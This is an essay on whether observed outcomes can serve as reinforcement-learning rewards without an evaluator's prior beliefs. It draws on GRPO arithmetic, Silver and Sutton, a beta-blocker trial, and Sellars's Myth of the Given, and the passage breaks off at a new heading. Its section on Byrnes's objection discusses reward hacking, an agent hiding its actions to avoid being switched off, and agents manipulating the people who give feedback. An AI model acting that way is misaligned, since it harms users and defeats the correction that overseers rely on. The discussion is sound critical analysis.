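# Whether observed outcomes can supply training signals without prior evaluator theory

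## Rewards, outcomes and evaluators

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. Developers of large language models now use reinforcement learning for much of the work of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant or problem-solver, so the source of the rewards matters a great deal. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, rewards came mostly from people's opinions of what a model had written.

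Many researchers would rather take training signals from observed outcomes. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an expert who rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences ("prejudgement") will never reward a strategy that the expert underrates. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from signals in the environment such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's resting heart rate.

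An outcome, as used here, is what actually happens as a result of an action, whether or not anyone records it. Before a heart rate of 67 beats a minute can become a reward, somebody has to pick it out from everything else that happened, measure it, and decide whether 67 is good. Can outcomes supply a training signal by themselves, or do they become rewards only through concepts and assumptions that an evaluator already holds?

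### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to every token that could come next. It can therefore answer the same question differently on each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a training cycle that uses these differences by repeatedly sampling several answers, scoring them, and shifting the model's parameters towards the better ones.

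The arithmetic is easiest to follow in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If a group of $G$ answers has rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the "advantage" of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the question is one of Lambert's examples, the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77. The model tries four times and gets it right on the first and last attempts, so a checking program scores the answers 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth answers and lowers it for the tokens in the other two. Implementations usually limit the size of the step, and many add a penalty for drifting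 too far from the starting model.

The exact figures depend on how one computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by three instead of four, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample, shrinks the advantages to about ±0.87 but doesn't change their signs.

Only differences within the group count. Had all four answers been right, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from four perfectly accurate scores. Rescaling makes no difference either: scores of 7, 3, 3, 7 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives +1, −1, −1, +1 again. And since every token in an answer gets the same advantage, a botched step in an answer that came out right by luck gets the same encouragement as a sound one. (Process supervision, which rewards the steps behind a result as well as the result, is an attempt to deal with this.)

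The formula also has no term for the source of the scores. In *DeepSeekMath* they came from a second model that had learned to score answers. The trainers sampled 64 answers to each question, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. Other systems replace the scoring model with a checking program and leave the rest of the training method unchanged.

The two standard methods for producing scores are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and a reward model learns from those comparisons which answers people prefer. The reward model then scores new answers during training, so the reward is in effect a forecast of human opinion. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, usually a program, that checks each answer and issues the reward.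 The verifier may compare a final answer with a reference answer, such as 77, or run code against tests whose correct results the programmer already knows.

### From an event to an update

RLVR seems the purer case because no rater gives an opinion of the answer. Breaking a reward into its parts helps show how much human choice remains, and more of those parts are visible in a reward from the physical world than in one for an arithmetic problem.

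Silver and Sutton's examples include a health assistant whose reward combines a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A simpler version would use only resting heart rate, giving the assistant a reward of 1 if it falls over the following month and 0 otherwise. This is cruder than anything they propose, since they would also let the user's feedback adjust the mix of signals. But every grounded reward contains some chain from measurement to reward, and with one signal the chain is short enough to inspect.

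| Link | What happens | What a person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The user follows some advice, and a month goes by | Which of the advice's many consequences to look at |
| Measurement | A watch estimates the user's pulse | The device, and when to distrust it |
| Record | "Resting heart rate: 67" goes into a database | What counts as rest, which hours to average, what to do about missing nights |
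| Score | A rule turns the record into 1 or 0 | The direction, the threshold, the waiting time |
| Update | The algorithm computes advantages and shifts the parameters | Which attempts to compare, and how large a step to take |

Every row of the table involves choices, but nobody chose how the user's heart responded. Once the rule is in place, no rater's opinion of the advice decides whether the heart rate fell, so advice that every cardiologist would have dismissed can still score 1. This differs from prejudgement, but it still depends on human judgement. An engineer exercises that judgement once, in setting the rule, instead of on each action, and the training run then applies the rule to every case.

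The arithmetic problem has the same links, but they are harder to see. Someone supplied the answer 77, and someone wrote the pattern that finds the final answer in a page of working. A clumsy pattern may mark "0.5" wrong because the key has "1/2", one of the verifier errors that Gupta and Joshi (2026) catalogue in *Checking the Checkers*. They also distinguish the reward a verifier emits from the reward its designer intends, which is useful for the health assistant too. The intended reward is the one the designers would give if they knew everything relevant about the outcome. In mathematics it usually means a correct final answer, but Gupta and Joshi remark that this is "already a choice", since a designer who cares about valid reasoning would count a 77 reached by luck as a failure.

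### What an evaluator has to hold already

People make the choices in the table because of what they believe. "Evaluator theory" here means the beliefs that someone must already hold to use an outcome as a reward. It has three parts: a view of what counts as the outcome, a belief that the measurement tracks that outcome, and a judgement that the outcome is worth having.

"Theory" may be too grand a word for the evaluator's beliefs. They may be unwritten, and the evaluator may be an engineer who set a threshold two years ago. But whoever rewards the health assistant for a falling heart rate presumably treats the user getting fitter as the outcome, resting heart rate as a sign of fitness, and fitness as something the user wants. The second belief has respectable support. Feng et al. (2024), who studied resting heart rate with a wearable watch, report that earlier research links a rising rate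 to the development of diabetes and high blood pressure. Without some background beliefs of this sort, the evaluator would have no reason to reward a drop from 87 to 67.

The evaluator can also fail because of the background. Beta-blockers are drugs that slow the heart by blocking its response to adrenaline and related hormones. In *Beta-Adrenergic Receptor Blockade Effects on Cardio-Pulmonary Exercise Testing in Healthy Young Adults*, Forton, Lamotte and colleagues (2022) gave 21 healthy young men a placebo, 2.5 mg or 5 mg of the beta-blocker bisoprolol on three separate days, in random order, and had them cycle to exhaustion three hours later. Neither the men nor the testers knew which treatment had been given. Average resting heart rate was 87 beats a minute on placebo, 73 on the lower dose and 67 on the higher one. Maximal oxygen uptake, a standard measure of aerobic fitness, was 39,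 39 and 37 millilitres per kilogram per minute. The researchers found no significant difference in oxygen uptake or in the heaviest workload the men could manage.

A single pill lowered average resting heart rate by 20 beats per minute without making anyone fitter. An assistant rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate would therefore be rewarded for steering the user towards the pill.

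The trial tested single doses in healthy men in their early twenties, so it cannot show what months of treatment would do to other people. But one way of lowering heart rate without improving fitness is enough to show that a lower rate does not prove the user got fitter. Some users may even become less fit while their reward rises, since *Esmolol acutely alters oxygen supply‐demand balance in exercising muscles of healthy humans* reports that beta-blockers can reduce exercise tolerance in people who take them.

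### Changing a learner, being evidence, settling the goal

Arguments about rewards from outcomes often conflate three questions that need separate answers. The causal question is whether an outcome can change the learner, the evidential question is whether the outcome is evidence of success, and the normative question is whether it can determine what counts as success.

Suppose four users ask an assistant to "improve my fitness" and each gets different advice: take brisk daily walks, listen to a health podcast, buy a new mattress, or ask a doctor for a beta-blocker. A month later, heart rate has fallen for the walker and the beta-blocker user but not for the other two. Scoring a fall as 1 and no fall as 0 gives 1, 0, 0, 1, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1, the same as in the sum-of-primes example.

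The outcomes do cause the model to change, because they enter the formula. But this is a very weak result, since any scores that differ within the group would also change the model, including scores from a coin toss.

The same numbers are poor evidence of fitness. Walking and the beta-blocker get the same update because nothing in the record distinguishes them. An evaluator could fix this by asking about medication or by replacing heart rate with a test of oxygen uptake. Both fixes are sensible, but they add theory, namely that drugs can slow a heart without training it and that oxygen uptake is a better sign of fitness than pulse. Accurate scores can also produce no update, as would have happened if all four users had taken up walking and become fitter. Scores can therefore produce an update without being good evidence of fitness, and the reverse is also possible.

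Even if the watch measures exactly what its makers say, whether the assistant succeeded still depends on what the user wanted. Doctors prescribe beta-blockers for stable angina partly because a slower heart needs less oxygen. The 20-beat drop may therefore be the whole purpose of treatment for a patient with angina, but it is irrelevant to a healthy user who wanted to run a faster ten kilometres. The assistant may have succeeded for the patient but not for the runner, even if the drug and the measured drop are the same.

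In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue more generally that a reward of "7" means nothing alone. A reward gets its meaning from the preferences over behaviour that it expresses, and many different sets of numbers express the same preferences, much as 7, 3, 3, 7 and 1, 0, 0, 1 produced the same advantages above. Lambert's introductory example of reinforcement learning is a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Physics determines how fast the room warms up, but a person chose 70°F because they like a warm room.

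One possible reply is Silver and Sutton's suggestion that users report how satisfied they are and that these reports adjust the reward over time. A satisfaction report is an outcome, because it happens in the world after the assistant acts, but it is also a person's judgement of how well things went. Much of the disagreement is about which of these descriptions explains why the report can serve as a training signal.

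Researchers and philosophers defend four main positions on whether observed outcomes can supply training signals without prior evaluator theory. Silver and Sutton argue that outcomes suffice, because a learner given enough real consequences, plus a little user feedback to guide it, will surpass the judgement of human raters. A second position draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who attacked "the given" (supposed knowledge that presupposes no other knowledge and yet supports all the rest), and holds that a bare outcome isn't evidence of anything until someone applies concepts to it. Some philosophers of science accept that every measurement depends on theory but argue that its result can still force its users to correct the theory they built it on. A fourth group would have evaluators judge an action or a plan before its outcome is known, since a system pursuing a measured outcome may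 reach it in a way that nobody wanted.

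## The case for rewards taken from outcomes

Prejudgement, Silver and Sutton argue, usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system's performance, since training steers it away from whatever its raters undervalue.

### How raters limit a learner

Suppose a running coach reads four training plans that a model has written for similar runners. Three are conventional and one looks odd, so the coach scores them 1, 1, 1, 0. Under GRPO, the odd plan gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58. The four runners then follow the plans, and only the runner on the odd plan gets faster. Scoring the same plans by whether the runners' times improved gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The odd plan now gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so training pushes the model in the opposite direction.

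One runner per plan is a tiny sample, so the odd plan may just have been lucky. Luck tends to average out over thousands of runners, but the coach's prejudice against odd plans doesn't. Each time the model writes one, the coach's score makes it less likely to write another.

Human ratings can train a model to produce better plans than its raters could, because raters may recognise a clever plan that they would never have thought of. Silver and Sutton's argument applies to strategies that look bad until they have worked, and their number presumably varies a lot from field to field.

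Proponents' best evidence comes from games. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, received a reward of 0 until the last move of each game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new opening sequences and used shapes that surprised human players. If a panel of professionals had scored each move, AlphaZero would probably have learned to avoid some of those openings and shapes.

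Go is an easy case because the rules determine who won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing systems never extended to open-ended problems, where there are many possible rewards and all of them seem ill-defined. They answer that the world is full of usable quantities, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, costs, error rates, sales and energy consumption. For a system looking for stronger materials, they suggest tensile strength, which is how much pull a material can withstand before it breaks.

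"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests using tensile strength from a materials simulator as a "grounded" reward. A simulator computes what a sample would do from equations that somebody chose, so the reward depends on physical theory before any sample exists. That may be sensible, since the physics of materials is more reliable than most people's opinions about them, but it isn't learning from the world without prior theory.

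Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by running experiments. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this approach. In a 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver calls human data "a kind of fossil fuel" and imagines releasing a language model into a society that thinks the Earth is flat. He argues that without contact with the world, the model would keep producing claims that the Earth is flat, however much it improved its own code.

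These examples are about beliefs, and they apply only partly to rewards. If a model predicts that a departing ship will shrink evenly to a dot, but a camera records the hull disappearing first, the difference shows how to correct the prediction, whatever outcome anyone prefers. A reward also needs a standard for which outcomes are better, because a heart rate of 67 can differ from a predicted 70 without being better or worse. So the history of science is good support for learning about the world from experience, but weaker support for getting goals from it.

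### Reports from people who have lived with the result

Silver and Sutton want to keep people involved in training. A user can report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they felt after exercise, or how much a headache hurts, and these reports count as grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton compare the learner to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, although people are a large part of that experience.

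The line they draw therefore separates opinions formed before the consequences from reports made after them. A pastry chef who reads a recipe is predicting, while the person who ate the cake has found out. If the two disagree about whether it tastes good, the eater wins. (Experiments have compared feedback given before and after people see the outcome, and they belong with the case for judging actions in advance.)

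The headache is the best of these examples because, when the goal is to relieve pain, a report of pain is about as close to the outcome as any measurement could be. Even so, the user has to understand the scale and answer honestly, and somebody has to decide when to ask. The timing matters because a drug that stops the pain for an hour but brings it back worse in the evening will score very well if the user is asked during that hour.

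### Two levels of reward

A single signal won't do for a general assistant, since users want different things. Silver and Sutton sketch a way of choosing among signals, which they describe as optimisation on two levels. It works roughly as follows:

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness" or "help me learn Spanish".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and puts out a single number, the reward. ("Agent" is the usual word for a system that acts and learns from what follows.) For the fitness goal the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for Spanish it might use exam results.
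3. The agent learns by trial and error to raise that number, with no person scoring its individual actions.
4. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network, which then selects or weights the signals differently.

A toy version has two signals and two weights:

$$r_w = w_1 \times (\text{fall in resting heart rate}) + w_2 \times (\text{extra daily steps, in thousands})$$

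If $\pi_w$ is the behaviour that earns the most reward under weights $w$, and $S$ is the user's satisfaction with that behaviour, the two levels are

$$\max_w \; S(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_w]$$

The network might start with a weight of 1 for each beat per minute taken off the user's pulse and 0 for each thousand steps added. A beta-blocker that lowers the pulse by 20 beats scores 20, and a walking routine that lowers it by 5 beats and adds 3,000 steps scores 5, so the agent recommends the drug. A month later the user complains of being no fitter, and the network changes the weights to 0.1 and 1. The drug now scores 2 and the walking routine 3.5, so the agent recommends walking. One complaint has redirected a system that may process thousands of sensor readings a day, which is what Silver and Sutton mean when they write that a little human data could support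 a lot of autonomous learning.

However, the correction depends on the user complaining. In the bisoprolol trial, the drug did not significantly change the heaviest workload the men could manage, so a user on a similar dose might not notice anything wrong. They might even be delighted that the number on their watch has gone down. Their satisfaction report would then confirm the mistake, and nothing would prompt the upper level to change the weights.

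### Which beliefs the proposal still needs

The two-level proposal needs all three parts of evaluator theory, although it moves them around.

The user judges what is worthwhile, first by stating a goal and then by reporting satisfaction. The designers decide which sensors to connect, which limits what can count as an outcome. The reward network also encodes the belief that heart rate is related to fitness. Silver and Sutton don't specify how it gets there, but a network that selects heart rate in response to the word "fitness" has presumably learned the connection from people, most likely from text. The proposal makes this belief easier to revise, because a user can change the network's weights by reporting dissatisfaction, without knowing why the weights were wrong.

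The proposal does drop a fourth belief that prejudgement needs, about which actions lead to the outcome. The running coach needed a theory of training to score the plans, but the person with the stopwatch only needed to know that faster is better. Dropping this belief is a substantial advantage, since theories of how to reach a goal are often the least reliable part of an expert's knowledge. The argument about the ceiling can therefore be entirely right even though outcomes still need an evaluator to turn them into rewards.

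### Selection without a judge

Natural selection looks like a much purer case. Squirrels that hid their nuts badly tended to leave fewer descendants, and squirrels now hide nuts well. Consequences shaped the behaviour without anyone having to decide that starving was bad.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a formal account of how such a process could produce rewards. They separate fitness, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward that the agent learns from during that life. Let $h$ be the life history of an agent that learns with reward function $r$ in environment $E$, and let $F(h)$ be its fitness. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest fitness on average across environments:

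$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_E[F(h)]$$

In one experiment the agents lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each time step without hunger added one to an agent's fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and gave the agents 75,000 steps to learn.

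Many reward functions did better than rewarding agents only for not being hungry, which was exactly what fitness counted. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only. The size of the thirst penalty mattered too, because some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents didn't eat often enough.

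In a second experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, and in one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function encouraged opening boxes from the start, so its agents already knew how to open them when food appeared. Agents with fitness-based rewards still had to learn that boxes led to food. Rewarding success directly may therefore not be the best way to increase it, even when success can be measured perfectly.

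Singh and his co-authors wrote the fitness function themselves, so their experiments still depend on an evaluator. Nobody writes one in nature, where "fitness" is a biologist's summary of who left descendants. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to nature by letting rewards evolve through simulated births and deaths. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, presumably because survival no longer distinguished good reward functions from bad ones. GRPO similarly gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct.

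Natural selection shows that outcomes can shape a learner, and even the rewards it learns from, with no evaluator present. This settles the causal question, but it is much less help with the evidential one. Survival is some evidence that a trait helped in the environment where it evolved, but it isn't evidence of success at anything else. Natural selection doesn't help with the normative question at all, since it also produces outcomes that people consider bad, such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

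However, selection complicates the idea that evaluator theory must come first. The thirst penalty has the same effect as a belief that water matters, and the search found it without anyone supplying that belief. Human judgement presumably goes back to a similar process, so not every evaluator can have needed an earlier one. This is probably the best argument for learning from outcomes alone. But it is of limited use to someone building a health assistant, because selection favours whatever leaves descendants, and the builder wants something else.

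Silver and Sutton's proposal has the same two-level structure, with user satisfaction in place of fitness. They note that one can view human feedback as the agent's overall objective, which the system pursues by constructing a more detailed reward for itself. This substitution brings the evaluator back, because a user's satisfaction, unlike an animal's survival, involves a judgment.

*Reward is enough* makes a broader claim, that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward among many and suggest that almost any reward might produce a capable system. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation. This claim concerns only what such a system could do. In *Scalar reward is not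 enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) challenged the hypothesis on alignment, that is, whether the system would do what people want.

In the pebble example, Silver and colleagues also list quarrying and shaping new pebbles as a sign of the skill that a simple reward can produce, but someone who wanted the agent to clear a beach would consider this cheating.

### Byrnes's objection

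Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, focused on this kind of problem in a detailed 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton. Byrnes agrees that learning from experience could produce superhuman systems, but he argues that their proposal leaves specification gaming (also called reward hacking) unsolved. This means that an agent can earn high reward through behaviour its programmers didn't want. For example, a powerful agent rewarded for its user's fitness might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise for ever.

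Byrnes argues that adding a second level doesn't help if every option on the first level is bad. For example, the reward network might set the weights on 100 signals, such as body mass index, company profits and "likes". If a sufficiently capable agent would behave dangerously under every setting of those weights, user feedback can only change which dangerous setting is used.

Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward as they go. If a system starts making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people adjust the goals they set each other when someone games them, and concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They add that learning from physical experience takes time, which may slow AI progress.

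Byrnes grants that correcting rewards by trial and error works today and will keep working for a while, but he expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the correction as another obstacle. Such an agent might hide what it is doing until nobody can switch it off. Some errors could also kill the user whose feedback is needed to correct them. When Hannah Fry interviewed Silver in April 2025, she pointed out that an assistant told only to minimise resting heart rate could aim for zero. Silver replied that human feedback would guide the choice of measures, but said that a great deal of research remained to be done.

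*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a better technical reply than the paperclip story. It studies how people's preferences between behaviours can repair a faulty reward, and gives a guarantee that regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best possible behaviour, grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many rounds would make it about ten times smaller.

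To test the guarantee, the researchers built three small artificial worlds and spoiled the reward in each by adding a bonus to three transitions. Behaviour that was optimal under the spoiled rewards ranked only at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles under the true rewards. So a reward that starts out badly wrong can still be repaired, at least in principle.

In that test, the learner knew how its world worked, and the simulated preferences followed a standard statistical model. Every possible transition also had its own adjustable weight, so some setting of the weights was certain to match the true reward. Byrnes claims that the signals Silver and Sutton would use have no such setting, and neither side has shown whether he is right. The guarantee that the average shortfall shrinks over time also doesn't rule out a fatal early mistake, and it doesn't cover an agent that manipulates the people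 giving the preferences.

The reply seems good enough for a modest health assistant, whose mistakes are mostly reversible and whose users can switch it off. But Byrnes has the stronger argument so far about the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton hope to build, because their proposal relies on correction where it is least dependable. This doesn't establish that every such agent would be dangerous, and Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, he was still warning about "ruthless sociopathic" AI.

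Silver's more recent answer is to train agents inside simulations, where developers could watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. WIRED quotes him as saying, "We can actually see what kind of behavior emerges from this". Someone would still have to decide which behaviour is acceptable before the agent affected the real world. That is close to prejudgement, but of a whole agent instead of a single action.

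Sutton's recent views give another reason for caution. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, an agent that behaved well in simulation would later meet situations its developers had never seen it handle.

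## Sellars' dilemma and the case that a bare outcome is no evidence

Traditional empiricist philosophers gave observation much the same role in human knowledge that Silver and Sutton give to signals from the world in training. The empiricists held that a person can see that an apple is red without knowing anything else, and that everything else people know about the world rests on observations like this one.

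Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), argued that no observation can play that part, and called the belief that some can the "Myth of the Given". The main argument is in part VIII, which editors have also reprinted separately under its original title, *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*

### The argument against a foundation

Sellars starts with the conditions a foundation of knowledge would have to meet. People would have to know the facts in it without inferring them and without already knowing any other particular facts or general truths. These facts would also have to be the final basis for judging every other factual claim.

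Knowing something without inferring it is different from knowing it without knowing anything else. Someone who glances at a lime and says "This is green" hasn't inferred anything, but they may still need to know that daylight is good for judging colours and that a green lamp isn't. Sellars agrees that people observe things without inference, but he denies that they can do so without background knowledge. He regards confusing these two kinds of knowing as part of the myth.

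The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Observation reports can support other claims only if they have some authority, which means that they are worth believing.
2. Their authority can't all come from other statements, because then every observation would be an inference.
3. It must therefore come from the circumstances in which someone makes the report. "This is green" is worth believing because the speaker says it in front of something green.
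4. Perhaps the speaker is following a rule to say "green" in front of green things. But thunder doesn't follow a rule just because it regularly comes after lightning. To follow the rule, the speaker must be aware that the thing is green, and this awareness would need authority of its own. An awareness that vouched for itself would be the given again.
5. Perhaps the speaker has merely acquired a reliable habit of saying "green" in front of green things. The report then works like a thermometer reading, from which somebody else can infer how things are.
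6. For the report to express the speaker's own knowledge, however, the speaker has to recognise its authority. That takes knowing that reports of this kind are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions.
7. This is general knowledge about the world. So the observation depends on other knowledge and can't be a foundation in the required sense.

The argument depends mostly on the sixth step. When a thermometer reads 39°C, it is the nurse who knows that the patient has a fever, because she knows what the reading indicates. Sellars in effect requires an observer both to produce the reading, as the thermometer does, and to know what it indicates, as the nurse does. His reason is that calling a state "knowledge" not only describes it but also places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Anyone who shares this view of knowledge will accept the step,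 but part VIII contains little to persuade someone who thinks that knowledge is just a dependable connection between beliefs and facts.

### How the regress stops

The sixth step seems to rule out a first observation. Jones, Sellars's imaginary speaker, can observe that a lime is green only if he knows that his reports are reliable. Presumably he can learn this only from earlier observations, which would require the same knowledge.

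Sellars answers that Jones must now know that his reports are reliable and be able to cite past cases as evidence, but he needn't have known at the time what those cases showed. As a child he may have said "green" at limes and lawns purely out of habit. He can remember those occasions and use them as evidence today, even though none of them amounted to knowledge at the time.

The same thing can happen with medical records. Suppose a clinic recorded every patient's resting pulse and oxygen uptake for years without knowing the two were related. An analyst could later compare them and use the old records as evidence that a slow pulse tends to go with fitness. So the theory that makes an outcome evidence doesn't have to exist when the outcome happens. If evaluator theory has to be "prior", it can only be prior in the sense that the evidence depends on it, since the data may well be older than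 the theory.

A sceptic could still ask why Jones should trust his memory, or his reports as a whole. Klemick, in *Sellars’s Two Responses to Skepticism*, finds two separate arguments in Sellars against scepticism about empirical justification. One is pragmatic. The other is that people's thoughts couldn't be about the world unless their perceptual beliefs were likely to be true. Even if this argument works for perception, it doesn't justify trusting a watch, because people could still think about heart rates if every watch were wrong. Trusting a watch requires ordinary evidence, such as a comparison with a nurse's count.

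Sellars concludes that theories rest on observation reports and that those reports also rest, in a different way, on theories. He rejects both the picture of knowledge as resting on a foundation and the picture of it as a closed circle. Science is rational, in his view, because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". A team building a health assistant can doubt the watch while trusting the laboratory test of oxygen uptake, and can doubt the test later. But if the team doubted both, along with everything else it believed about hearts, it couldn't learn anything about fitness from a reading.

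### Two later versions

Willem deVries and Timm Triplett restated the argument in terms of two requirements on the given, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* also uses. The given would have to be epistemically independent, meaning that it counts as knowledge, or at least as justified, whatever its relations to the person's other cognitive states. It would also have to be epistemically efficacious, meaning that it can support other beliefs.

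Only something that is true or false can serve as a premise, so a bare sensation isn't efficacious. A judgement such as "this is green" can serve as a premise, but every such judgement that Sellars examines depends on other knowledge, so it isn't independent. The *Encyclopedia* entry points out that he works through candidates one by one and has no complete list of them. It therefore treats the argument as a strong challenge to defenders of the given to produce an example, not as a final refutation. Its thirteen-step reconstruction also assumes that if one piece of knowledge presupposes another, the relation between them is inferential, which a defender of the given could dispute.

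BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, tried to cover all the candidates at once. Suppose that some feature is supposed to make a belief basic, for example that the believer formed it by looking at a nearby object in good light. The believer would then need an argument like this:

- This belief has the feature.
- Beliefs with the feature are very likely to be true.
- So this belief is very likely to be true.

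BonJour argues that at least one of the two premises has to be empirical, because pure reasoning can't establish that a particular belief about the world is true. The supposedly basic belief therefore depends on another empirical belief.

BonJour uses a dilemma to reject the reply that the believer simply apprehends the fact, with no further belief involved. If the apprehension has a content, such as that the book is red, it can support a belief but needs support itself. Without content, it needs no support, but it also gives the believer no reason to think anything. He argues that no state in between could justify a belief without needing justification, because asserting something is what enables a state to justify a belief and also what makes it need justification.

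Philosophers now call this the Sellarsian dilemma, although BonJour wasn't sure that Sellars actually made the argument. BonJour later changed his mind and became a foundationalist.

### From observations to rewards

Sellars was writing about people who report what they see. He didn't apply his argument to rewards, but its parts fit the health assistant quite closely.

Suppose the user's watch records a resting heart rate of 67, down from 87. One can treat 67 as a bare number, which requires no evaluator theory. It can then go into the scoring rule and change the model, but so could any arbitrary number, and neither would be evidence that the user is fitter. One can also treat 67 as a sign of fitness. It is then evidence, but only for somebody who knows that a lower resting pulse is a reliable sign of fitness in the circumstances, and that knowledge is evaluator theory.

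"Epistemic Principles", a lecture Sellars published in 1975, shows why an observer needs background knowledge. Jones sees a red apple and can defend his belief by reasoning that he has just had the thought "Here is a red apple", that no countervailing conditions obtain, and that there is therefore good reason to believe a red apple is in front of him. A designer can reason in a similar way that the watch has just recorded a fall of 20 beats, that nothing unusual is affecting the user's heart, and that there is therefore good reason to think the user is fitter. The designer needs a lot of medical knowledge to specify what would count as a countervailing condition. In the trial, bisoprolol was affecting the hearts of the men who took it, so the usual conclusion was false, although the readings may have been accurate.

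The word "experience" can hide this step. BonJour notes that it can mean either a person's awareness of something or the thing they are aware of. When people say that a doctor has learned from experience, they mean that the doctor has understood what happened to past patients. A stream of sensor readings is experience only in the weaker sense that things have happened and left a record. Silver and Sutton may be right that a learner can get a great deal out of such a stream, but people's respect for an experienced doctor doesn't automatically extend to the stream.

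The analogy fails in one respect, because a reward of 1, unlike the report "This is green", doesn't assert anything and so can't be false. The designer's belief that the rule gives a 1 to users who have succeeded needs justification, but the reward itself doesn't. This narrows the conclusion, since a programmer who rewards a falling pulse just to see what the model will do doesn't need a theory of fitness.

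The dilemma also leaves open the normative question of whether outcomes can settle what is worth having. Part VIII is about how people know what is the case, so showing that outcomes can't settle the normative question would take a separate argument. Sellars did see a parallel with ethics. The *Encyclopedia* quotes his remark that analysing facts about knowledge entirely into other kinds of fact would be a mistake "of a piece with the so-called 'naturalistic fallacy' in ethics", the supposed error of defining goodness in purely natural terms.

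### Who has to know

Sellars's sixth step requires the speaker to recognise the authority of their own report. A training run divides the speaker's role among the watch that takes the reading, the program that scores it, the model that changes in response, and the people who set up the run.

BonJour similarly argues that someone whose beliefs are reliable, but who has no idea that they are, can still be useful to an observer who does know. The observer can treat this person as "a kind of cognitive thermometer" and draw well-founded conclusions from their beliefs. Likewise, a designer who knows what a falling pulse indicates can use the watch and the scoring program as instruments. Only the designer needs this knowledge, so the model can learn without the "prior evaluator theory" that an evaluator has to hold.

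A language model complicates this slightly because it has already been pretrained on a great deal of text about hearts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars accepted late in his career that an animal can go from "smoke here" to "fire nearby", but held that only humans state the general principle that where there's smoke there's fire. Language models routinely write out such principles. If that is enough for knowledge, the model has some evaluator theory, mostly from human text, before training on outcomes starts. Otherwise, the designers still have to supply the theory.

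In either case, an update like GRPO's doesn't take the model's knowledge into account. Even if a model can correctly explain that beta-blockers don't make people fitter, the rewards may still train it to recommend them.

### Reliability that nobody knows about

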